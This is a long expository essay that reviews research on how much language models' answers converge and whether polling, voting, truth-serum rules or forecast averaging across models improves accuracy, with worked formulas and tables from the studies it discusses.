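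One commenter objected that the matching answers showed shared bias, not coordination, because the models might be repeating common patterns without thinking about each other. The author replied with an extract from Claude's written reasoning, in which it looked for a "Schelling point answer" that other models would also choose. The extract shows that Claude understood the game, but not that this reasoning produced the match, since the models might name "Paris" anyway when asked for a European capital. The author agreed that it would be useful to see what the models answer when they aren't told to match.

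Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, made that comparison. They took multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham and put them to language models. Under one instruction the model simply picked an option. Under another it earned points only if it chose the same option as a partner. If mⱼ of n players choose option j, the chance that two randomly chosen players match is:

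match rate = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Aharon and colleagues multiply this by the number of options, so that random choices score about 1.

| | Amsterdam: just pick | Amsterdam: match a partner | Nottingham: just pick | Nottingham: match a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

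The Nottingham scores mean that, on a question with five options, people matched 24% of the time when they just picked and 44% of the time when they tried to match. The Llama models already matched 44% of the time without trying, and trying raised this only to 50%. So the commenter seems to have been mostly right, since most of the models' agreement was there before they tried to match. Trying did add some agreement, and "pond" may be an example, since it is not an obvious answer to "A minor lake".

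Each row for the models pools repeated runs of two or three closely related models, which helps them match. Aharon and colleagues found that mixed groups from several families matched less, and in Nottingham they did clearly worse than people. One question offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose money. The models most often chose chocolate, and they matched slightly better when they were not trying to (2.80 against 2.71). More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option listed, a poor way to match because the researchers shuffled the order.

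### Answers that match without anyone asking

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same effect in ordinary use. They extracted 26,070 open-ended queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. These queries have many acceptable answers, such as a request for a social media page's motto. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these queries. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1, with the least likely tokens excluded.

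To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model, a program that turns a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with related content get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two answers, their cosine similarity is:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Randomly paired answers, mostly to different queries, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same query 50 times, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

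Answers from different models were nearly as alike. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers of 25 models to each query and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 would have come from one model if every model had kept to its own kind of answer. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) calculates that they would have come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. So the models' answers overlapped a good deal, but one could still partly tell the models apart.

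Raising the temperature helped only a little. Jiang and colleagues raised it to 2 and added min-p sampling, a filter that drops tokens much less likely than the leading one, to keep the text coherent. Fewer pairs of answers scored above 0.9, but 81% still scored above 0.7 and 61% above 0.8. The small effect is not very surprising, because a temperature of 2 only reduces a nine-to-one preference between two tokens to three to one. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity, so min-p's failure here is weak evidence about other remedies.

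### Similar wording and similar judgement

The models' answers do converge, but much of the raw similarity score comes from answering the same question. Two answers to the same query share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will score well above 0.1 even if their ideas have nothing in common. For a fairer baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues used answers that Jiang's team had shared from 43 of the models. They measured the similarity between answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The typical score was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, compared with the 61% that Jiang and colleagues found among all pairs even with min-p.

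Jiang and colleagues had reported that models' metaphors about time formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model sort the answers by their central idea, without embeddings, and found that 90% of the 2,150 shared answers used the river and only 3% used weaving. The river also appeared in 81% of answers from a newer set of 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore reject the two clusters but find even more concentration on a single idea. Time was, however, one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

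It is unknown whether people would give more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so human writers might also use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but left them out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Wording and choice of metaphor matter little in a vote. A thousand metaphors about rivers may be dull, but they aren't mistakes. "The contract is valid because both parties signed it" and "The contract is invalid because only one party signed it" share most of their words but are opposite votes, while two long opinions without a sentence in common can be the same vote. Only a shared verdict can mislead a majority, and only when it is wrong or rests on something other than evidence.

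A default answer can be mistaken for a considered one. In the forum experiment, four of the five models answered "North Korea" to "The worst country", and Claude answered "None". The models were trying to match each other, so the four answers were guesses about which country the others would name. A reader who saw only the tally might mistake them for four separate assessments of which country is worst.

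Jiang and colleagues also studied judgement, by comparing models' ratings of answers with the average rating from 25 people. The models' ratings agreed less with that average when the answers were of similar quality or when the people disagreed among themselves. Some of that drop is automatic, because there is less to agree about when all the answers are about equally good. The comparison is between models and people, so it doesn't measure how often several models would make the same misjudgement. The shared wrong answers on leaderboards are much better evidence of that.

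### Where the sameness comes from

Jiang and colleagues do not establish why the models give similar answers. They suggest that developers may use overlapping data or train their models on text that other models wrote, or that later training may be the cause. They also noticed that GPT and Qwen models tended to resemble even models from other families. We would expect this if other developers had trained on GPT and Qwen output, but the companies keep their training details secret.

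In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that preference training made models' answers only modestly more alike. In this training, a model learns from pairs of answers ranked by quality, so if raters reward the same safe style, we would expect every model to drift towards it. The paper studied four models from two families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Their answers were already very alike after supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, with an average similarity above 0.7 for most queries.

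That order may not hold for every model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model that went through the same three stages of training. One version's answers lost their variety during supervised fine-tuning, while the other's kept some until preference training sharply reduced it. The paper also reports that a model trained on synthetic data from two related "teacher" models reproduced their narrow range of answers, so it recommends using several teachers with different training.

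Fortier and colleagues then asked whether fine-tuning creates the sameness or brings out what the base model had already learned. They fine-tuned a small Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they would test. The model still developed favourite images for most topics, such as the river for time. Next they added one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, along with other food metaphors for the other topics. The sandwich did not become common, and 48% of the model's metaphors about time still used the river. When the added metaphor instead used an image the model already preferred, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic.

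Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify these preferences but not introduce them. That is a little too strong, because fine-tuning did introduce a food metaphor when it was repeated five to seven times among roughly a thousand examples. But the base model clearly had preferences already, and with suitable prompts base models converged on favourite answers without any fine-tuning. Similarly, in Bone and colleagues' hiring experiment, the base models shared some rejections, and many more after further training.

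This makes the original training text the most likely source, but none of these experiments varied that text while keeping everything else fixed. In a preliminary check, Fortier and colleagues found that how often an image appeared in the training text did not by itself predict which image the model would prefer.

### What interaction adds

So far each model has answered alone. If copies can see each other's choices, they may settle on an answer that none of them favoured at the start. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a naming game among copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy sees only its own last five encounters, and its only reason to prefer a word is that others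 might use it.

A copy's memory has only 1,365 possible states, so the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word in each state and used these probabilities to simulate very large groups. They did this for four models and 11 word pairs, such as "her" and "his", chosen because models were known to be biased about them.

Interaction often strengthened a preference the copies already had, but it could also create one. Copies of GPT-4o began with no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98%, and groups of a thousand practically always. In other cases interaction reversed the initial preference. A single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

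Group size matters because luck matters less in a large group. In a group of three, whichever word gets ahead in the first few encounters usually wins. In a group of a thousand these accidents cancel out, and what remains is any slight tilt in how the model responds to its recent history. That tilt need not show in its first choice. A model might start out even between two words, for instance, but abandon one of them more readily after a failed match. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. (Large groups of Llama copies never settled at all on two of the pairs.)

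Unlike a majority vote among separate copies, a large group of interacting copies may reliably settle on an answer other than the model's most common one. Polling the copies beforehand would not reveal this. Four models made nearly identical first choices between "her" and "his", but two settled on "her" and two on "his".

Flint and colleagues studied only groups of copies. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) compared groups of five copies of the same model with a group of ten different open models. The models played a game in which they proposed laws for dilemmas about AI, argued for them and voted. A winning proposal earned its author ten points, and a tie earned everyone five.

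Copies of Llama 2 voted for their own proposals 87% of the time, while no model in the mixed group did so more than 44% of the time. Copies also changed their vote between rounds less often than models in the mixed group (43% of the time against 72%) and more often returned a vote to a model that had supported them (45% against 16%). Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models makes deliberation less insular.

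Group size explains some of this, however. The first proposer's rule won 25% of the time among five copies and 12% in the mixed group of ten, where chance alone would give 20% and 10%. Size can't explain the whole difference in how often models changed their votes, since random voters would change 80% of the time in a group of five and 90% in a group of ten. Each model played only one game per dilemma against its own copies, and the researchers ran no statistical tests on those games. The self-voting also shows that identical behaviour need not produce identical votes, since five copies that all vote for themselves produce a five-way tie.

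Neither game had a right answer. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, used claims that are true or false, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. Over 73,080 exchanges, Dhayalkar measured how eight small open models changed their confidence in a claim after seeing another's opinion, and then simulated populations of 10,000 that followed the same rules. Suppose the average confidence starts at m(0) and each round of exchanges raises it by a small amount b. After T rounds it is:

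m(T) = min(1, m(0) + T·b)

If b is one percentage point, a group that starts out 30% confident reaches certainty after 70 rounds. A more sceptical group also reaches certainty, but takes longer. In the simulations, populations became confident of false claims with four of the eight models, and changing who was connected to whom made almost no difference. The largest of the eight has only nine billion parameters, so these results may not hold for frontier models.

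## Polling models many times on questions that cannot be checked

Polling copies of a model separately keeps one copy's mistake from spreading to the others. It is also simple, because it takes only one model and no answer key. In the best-known method, self-consistency, a program asks a model the same question many times, has it reason afresh each time and keeps the most common final answer. This works well in mathematics, but much less reliably on questions of fact or judgement that nobody can check.

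### Why voting helps in mathematics

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Models usually took the most likely token at every step, which produces a single chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains at random, ignored the reasoning and counted the final answers. In one example, about a woman who sells her spare eggs, two chains reach $18 by different routes, while a third makes a mistake and reaches a different figure.

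The largest model they tested was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters:

| Test | Single chain | Vote of 40 chains | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 41% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that take several steps) | 75.3% | 81.6% | 26% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 88.7% | 24% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% | 19% |
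| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 79.0% | 80.7% | 8% |

These models are old, but the method is still used. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that the method typically improves results on tests of this kind by 5% to 20%.

Voting helps here, as with the small Llama model's competition problems, because wrong answers to a sum rarely match. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, and its wrong attempts are spread evenly over six other numbers. With 41 attempts, the right answer is the most common one about 99% of the time. If the model is instead right 40% of the time on a yes/no question, all its wrong attempts give the same answer, and a vote of 41 is right only about 10% of the time.

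The count also contains information that the model's own probabilities do not. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each chain by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length, and PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than with the plain vote. The model gave its good and bad chains about the same probability.

### Five models and four sets of questions

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling also helps when there is nothing to check the answers against. Their questions had known answers, but they used these only for marking. Three of the four question sets had 100 questions each: BoolQ, on facts; Com2Sense, on whether a short scenario makes sense; and Predict-the-Future, on events that happened after the models' training. The fourth had 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be too hard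 for the models of the time.

Five open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, answered every question 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1. The researchers combined each model's answers separately and also pooled the five models into a crowd of 125 votes. They compared five aggregation rules. Two were a majority vote and a rule that took the answer given with the highest stated confidence. Two others weighted the votes, either by confidence or by how popular the model expected the answer to be. The fifth, the surprisingly popular rule, picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

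No rule did consistently better than a single answer. The table compares the average performance of one answer with that of a majority vote of 25 answers at temperature 1.

| Model | BoolQ: one answer | BoolQ: vote | Last Exam: one answer | Last Exam: vote | Forecasts: one answer | Forecasts: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% | 61% | 27% | 29% | 53% | 54% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74% | 80% | 10% | 12% | 50% | 49% |
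| GPT-oss-120B | 80% | 80% | 12% | 9% | 49% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 77% | 28% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70% | 70% | 21% | 20% | 52% | 52% |

The other rules tended to raise one model's score and lower another's. For example, weighting votes by expected popularity raised Gemma's score on BoolQ from 61% to 70% but lowered GPT-oss-20B's from 74% to 67%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each vote's score is about eight to ten percentage points, so the experiment is good evidence against a large, dependable gain but can't rule out a small one.

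The much worse results for voting on Com2Sense are hard to believe. GPT-oss-20B's answers were right 62.5% of the time on average, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of questions. Both figures can be true only if, on the questions the majority got wrong, an average of at least 39% of answers were correct. Votes that close would often go the other way in a second poll, yet the most common answer on Com2Sense changed in only 1.5% of cases when the researchers changed the temperature. The average and the vote probably come from different sets of answers, so the drop is poor evidence that voting does harm.

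Across all four sets, changing the temperature altered the most common answer in 2.9% of cases. The figure may be so low partly because the prompt told the models to answer with just "yes" or "no". Self-consistency gets its variety from different chains of reasoning, and a model that replies with a single word has none to vary unless it reasons first, as some of these models may have done. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider yes/no questions the most favourable case for polling. The answers are certainly the easiest to count, but because only one wrong answer is possible, all the models that make a mistake give the same one.

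### Answers that are more popular than people predict

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) designed the surprisingly popular rule for questions that most people get wrong. Their paper, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, uses the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large and historic city in the state. A minority know the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because both groups are about equally sure.

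The rule asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It then chooses "yes" if:

actual share of "yes" > average predicted share of "yes"

and otherwise chooses "no". Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with these numbers:

| Group | Share of voters | Vote | Predicted share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know only that Philadelphia is a major city | 80% | Yes | 95% |
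| Know that the capital is Harrisburg | 20% | No | 80% |

The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%, but only 80% vote for it. "No" gets 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so it wins even though it lost the vote by four to one. The informed minority affects the result both by voting correctly and by predicting that most people will not.

The argument for the rule compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were not, and 90% would if it were. People know these figures but don't know which world they live in, so their predictions fall somewhere between 60% and 90%. In the real world the share is 60%, below almost every prediction, which shows that Philadelphia is not the capital. This works for any pair of figures, as long as each answer would be more popular if it were true than if it were false.

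Prelec had earlier used the same comparison to pay people for honest answers. His Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gives a person who chose answer k the score:

score = log(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α · Σⱼ xⱼ · log(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is this person's prediction of that share, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, and α sets its weight.

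In the Philadelphia example, the geometric means of the predictions are 91.8% for "yes" and 6.6% for "no". With natural logarithms and α equal to one, each "no" voter scores log(0.20/0.066), or 1.11, for the answer and loses nothing for the prediction, which was exactly right. Each "yes" voter scores −0.14 for the answer and −0.14 for the prediction. All the scores add up to zero, so the informed minority's total gain equals the uninformed majority's total loss.

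The scheme rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about other people's. Somebody who has heard of Harrisburg will expect more "no" votes than somebody who hasn't, and so expects "no" to get more votes than people predict on average. The guarantee requires everyone else to be honest too, and the crowd to be large enough. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that the required size depends on the respondents' prior beliefs, which the scheme's operator doesn't know.

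Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule with human crowds on 490 yes/no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

The art-price example is the closest to the problem with language models. Professionals who saw a work worth $100,000 had on average a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but their majority vote put it above that price only 10% of the time. Each of them knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, so the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by letting "expensive" win with about a quarter of the votes.

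### Why copies have no informed minority

The rule relies on differences in what people know. Prelec and colleagues assume that each person has private evidence, and that once the true answer is fixed, one person's evidence is independent of another's. Someone who votes "no" on Philadelphia has usually learned something that the "yes" voters haven't.

Copies of one model with the same prompt all know the same things. If 80 out of 100 copies say "yes" and 20 say "no", the 20 drew a different token but know no more about Harrisburg than the 80 do. Suppose the model also predicts, on average, that 92% of models will say "yes". These are the same totals as in the Philadelphia example, so the rule picks "no", but here no minority has knowledge that would justify it. The model might produce the same totals when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, and the rule would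 then overturn a correct answer.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked for votes and predictions in separate prompts, so the predictions could not depend on the votes. With copies of one model, the rule therefore compared how often the model answered "yes" with how often it predicted that language models would. The difference shows whether the model over- or underestimates how often other models give an answer. It is unclear why that would help identify the correct answer to a factual question, such as which city is the capital of Pennsylvania.

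A panel of different models could have an informed minority, since a large model may know things that small ones don't. But for the rule to work, that minority would also have to predict the others' mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found both. The models predicted the vote well, far better than they judged whether their own answers were right. Accurate predictions alone don't help the rule, because if every model predicts the vote accurately, no answer is surprisingly popular.

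*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness in mixed panels. It uses past answers to work out how often each model agrees with each of the others, instead of asking the models for predictions. Suppose two models are always right and two guess between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The surprisingly popular rule then picks the wrong answer, because agreement between the two accurate models is expected, while agreement between the two guessers is a surprise. The rule is right 75% of the time in this example, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote that breaks ties at random.

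Ai and colleagues prove that the correct answer's average lead is at least as large under majority vote as under the surprisingly popular rule. In a simulation with two options and four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, majority vote scored 85% and the surprisingly popular rule 80%. But the proof assumes that no question pushes a model below chance, and questions that do so are the ones the rule was invented for. It therefore leaves open whether the rule could rescue a panel that a question has misled. (Ai and colleagues also propose weighting rules that take account of how models depend on one another.)

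### The reversed rule on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam contains many misleading questions, and on these the surprisingly popular rule did very badly. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reversed the rule, so that it picked the answer with fewer votes than predicted, and it was then right on 80% of the 35 questions. They conclude that on this test the surprise signal points to the wrong answer.

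The obvious objection is that the exam's makers had thrown out the questions that models could answer. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that every question was first tested on several leading models, and one with an exact answer went forward only if they failed it. Experts, encouraged by a share of $500,000 in prizes, made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that would get past the models, and about 13,000 questions did. The organisers say that low scores are partly by design.

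Among yes/no questions, this filter keeps only those that the tested models answered wrongly. Any rule that follows similar models will then score below 50%, and its reverse will score above 50%. This effect is not specific to the surprisingly popular rule. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report an accuracy of 5.7% on these questions, apparently for the pooled majority vote, so reversing that vote would have scored about 94%.

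The comparison even slightly favours the surprisingly popular rule. With two options, if the reversed rule is right 80% of the time, the original is right about 20% of the time, or on seven of the 35 questions. The majority seems to have been right on two. A difference of five questions is too small to rely on, but it does not support the idea that the surprise signal made matters worse. Reversing the rule would not have worked on BoolQ, where the surprisingly popular answer was right between 60% and 82% of the time, depending on the model, so its opposite would have done worse than a coin toss.

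The objection doesn't explain everything, because the filter used earlier models, not the five in this experiment. If the earlier models had got these questions wrong by chance, the new ones should have been right about half the time. They were right between 10% and 28% of the time, so they were making the same mistakes as the earlier models. Some of the questions may have an obvious but wrong answer that would fool many people too, but a vote among these models still repeats the mistake.

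Stronger models have since done better on the exam, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest at 55.5% of the whole exam, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page. A crowd of today's best models would probably score much higher than 5.7% on the same 35 questions. The 5.7% came from a particular set of models on questions chosen to be too hard for models like them, so it is weak evidence of how often polling goes wrong in ordinary use.

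### Agreement about random strings

When models agree on a real question, it is hard to tell whether they share knowledge, a misconception or just a habit. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore created 10,000 prompts with no correct answer. Each contained 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance by the same formula as CAPA, Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each model uses each letter, so two models that both often choose "B" don't get a high kappa unless they also tend to choose the same letter for the same string. Kappa was as high as 0.35 for some pairs of models, and the pattern was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1. If both models used the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they agreed on 51% of the strings instead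 of the 25% expected by chance.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to shared biases in how the models process text, since there were no facts for them to share. That seems right, but the bias may be as trivial as a tendency to pick a letter the model has just seen. If the strings use all the printable characters on a keyboard, about three quarters of them contain a capital A, B, C or D, so two models with this tendency would often agree. The paper does not test for this.

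Such a habit might have no effect on a question about law or medicine, where the models have much more information. The shared wrong answers that Kim and colleagues counted on leaderboards are better evidence about real questions. Still, the random strings show that models with no evidence can agree more often than chance, so an observer can't infer from agreement alone that the models know something.

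### Less accurate but better calibrated

Shuo Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* also tested the truth serum on practical work, having four language models judge 871 code-review items. Several versions of the serum, as well as the surprisingly popular rule, were all about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. A smaller trial, with 150 questions from three general tests, showed the same pattern.

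The one-point loss is small but seems to have been consistent. The p-values that Liu reports, between 0.0039 and 0.031, are what an exact test would give if each version had changed the verdict on only six to nine items and been wrong every time. So the serum hardly ever disagreed with the majority, and when it did, the majority was probably right. We would expect this from a panel without an informed minority. Liu blames the models' shared training data, and adds that language models do not pursue a payment as the theory's respondents do and that their stated confidence is only another sampled output.

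The serum did better on calibration, which is the match between how confident a method is and how often it is right. Suppose a program reports 100% confidence whenever all four models agree, but unanimous panels are right only 90% of the time. Its confidence is then ten points too high. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over all levels of confidence, weighted by the number of items at each:

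expected calibration error = Σ (share of items at this level) · |accuracy − confidence|

Every version of the serum reduced this error by 21% to 32% compared with majority vote. Liu attributes this to the serum pulling extreme scores towards the middle. This occasionally makes a correct verdict wrong, but it also reduces the overconfidence of a unanimous panel. Liu therefore recommends using majority vote to reach a verdict and the serum to estimate how far to trust it. That estimate might help a team decide which code reviews to check by hand.

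### Fifteen models and Colombian law

These experiments used either one model at a time or panels of four or five. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested a larger and more varied panel of 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access.

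| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of the 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| Questions that at least one model got right | 98.4% |

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, because the models fail together. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one model missed may inflate that figure, since a single failing model necessarily agrees with itself. A majority of fifteen independent voters, each right 74.6% of the time, would have been right on about 98% of the questions, so the shared mistakes certainly made the vote less accurate.

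But "does not help" is too strong, because the vote scored almost ten points higher than the average model and beat 11 of the 15. It lost to the top four, so anyone who knew which models those were would do better to ask one of them. Manrique and colleagues knew because they had an answer key. A lawyer without one could go by general reputation, which would have worked quite well here because the leading models were mostly well-known. Someone with no idea which model to trust would have done better with the vote than with a random pick.

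If 15 models had each picked blindly among four options, at least one would have been right on about 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% figure is therefore weak support for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer almost every question and that voting fails to bring it out. The models were obviously not guessing on most of the questions, but luck may explain many of the correct answers on the 22 that only one, two or three models got right, and no aggregation rule can recover knowledge that the models lack.

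Two of the hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. The remedy in those cases is to give one model the document.

### Where polling still works

Polling helps most when a model can find the right answer but often makes mistakes, and those mistakes lead to different wrong answers. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% by voting alone, without a checker. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that polling succeeds in mathematics because a checker can filter out wrong answers, but that explains only the methods that use one.

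Even in mathematics, a model's wrong answers sometimes cluster on the same answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 128 problems each from MATH and the harder AIME competition, and sampled 200 answers to each problem. When a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME. These figures overstate the usual concentration, because a wrong answer needs a sizable share of the votes to come first. But on those problems, taking more samples would only have reinforced the wrong answer.

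On yes/no questions, polling can still remove random variation when the model gives the right answer more than half the time. If it answers a particular question correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote of 25 copies will be right about 98% of the time. The gain is small if the model nearly always gives the same answer, as these models did.

Disagreement within a poll can also be useful, since it shows that the model's answer varies from sample to sample. Agreement is harder to interpret. A later version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests treating agreement among models as a possible warning that a question needs checking. Applied to all questions, this rule would mostly flag correct answers, because models agree most readily on easy questions. It makes more sense for questions that people already have reason to think are misleading.

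When a checker does exist, such as a set of tests for a computer program, repeated sampling becomes much more powerful, because one correct attempt is enough and it doesn't have to win a vote. Even then, the result is only as good as the checker. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the checker passes a wrong solution with probability f, then:

chance that a solution which passes is right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

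If a model succeeds 30% of the time and a checker passes every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, about 90% of the solutions that pass are correct. This share does not depend on the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that some solution will pass, but *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that they cannot reduce the checker's rate of false passes.

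## Forecasts from a crowd of models

Anyone can check a forecast, but only after the outcome is known. Researchers can therefore ask models about events too recent to appear in their training data, and use a model's old forecasts to decide how far to trust its new ones. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no benefit from majority votes on forecasting questions. But probabilities give more information to combine than yes/no answers, and the best evidence that a crowd of models can help comes from them.

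### Twelve models and 925 people

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, asked 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for the probability of each of 31 events. The questions came from a three-month tournament in late 2023 on the forecasting website Metaculus, in which 925 people took part. Each model answered each question three times within two days of the question opening. The researchers then compared the models' median forecast with the human median at that point.

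They measured accuracy with the Brier score. If fᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. For an event with true probability q, a forecast f has an expected score of q(1−q) + (f−q)², so the best forecast is q.

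The models' median scored 0.20 and the human median 0.19, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.85). Thirty-one questions were enough to show that the models beat a constant 50%, but far too few to show that they matched people. The published averages and standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 0.08 on the difference between the two crowds, which is larger than either crowd's lead over a constant 50%. The human benchmark was also weaker than the figure of 925 forecasters suggests, because that figure counts everyone who made at least one forecast during the tournament, while the comparison used forecasts from the first day or two of each question.

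The crowd of models did not beat its best member either. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, and two other models also scored better than the median. The models' average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened. On 31 questions, that is a gap of about four events, which could be due to luck or to a shared lean towards "yes".

### Scatter and lean

Averaging deals with disagreement among forecasters but not with a lean they have in common. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the exact relation for forecasts p₁ to pₙ with average p̄ and outcome o:

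(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the score of the averaged forecast. The first term on the right is the average score of the members, and the second is the spread of their forecasts. The averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than its members do on average, and its advantage equals the spread. But the spread is measured from the crowd's own average, however far that average is from the outcome.

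Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 40% of the time, and that three models forecast them with or without a shared lean of 15 percentage points:

| | Three forecasts | Average member's expected score | Expected score of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter only | 20%, 40%, 60% | 0.267 | 0.240 |
| Scatter and a shared lean | 35%, 55%, 75% | 0.289 | 0.263 |

Averaging improves each crowd's score by 0.027. The first crowd's average is 40%, the best possible forecast, but the second's is 55%, which scores worse than always answering 50%. Adding more models with the same bias would only keep the average closer to 55%.

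Past results can help with both problems. A rule fitted to old questions can give erratic models less weight, which reduces scatter. If old forecasts ran 15 points too high, the rule can subtract 15 points from new ones. It can also subtract one model's forecast from another's, which cancels a lean that the two share and keeps the information that only one of them reflects. But if the lean changes on new questions, the correction introduces its own error.

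### Fifteen models and learned weights

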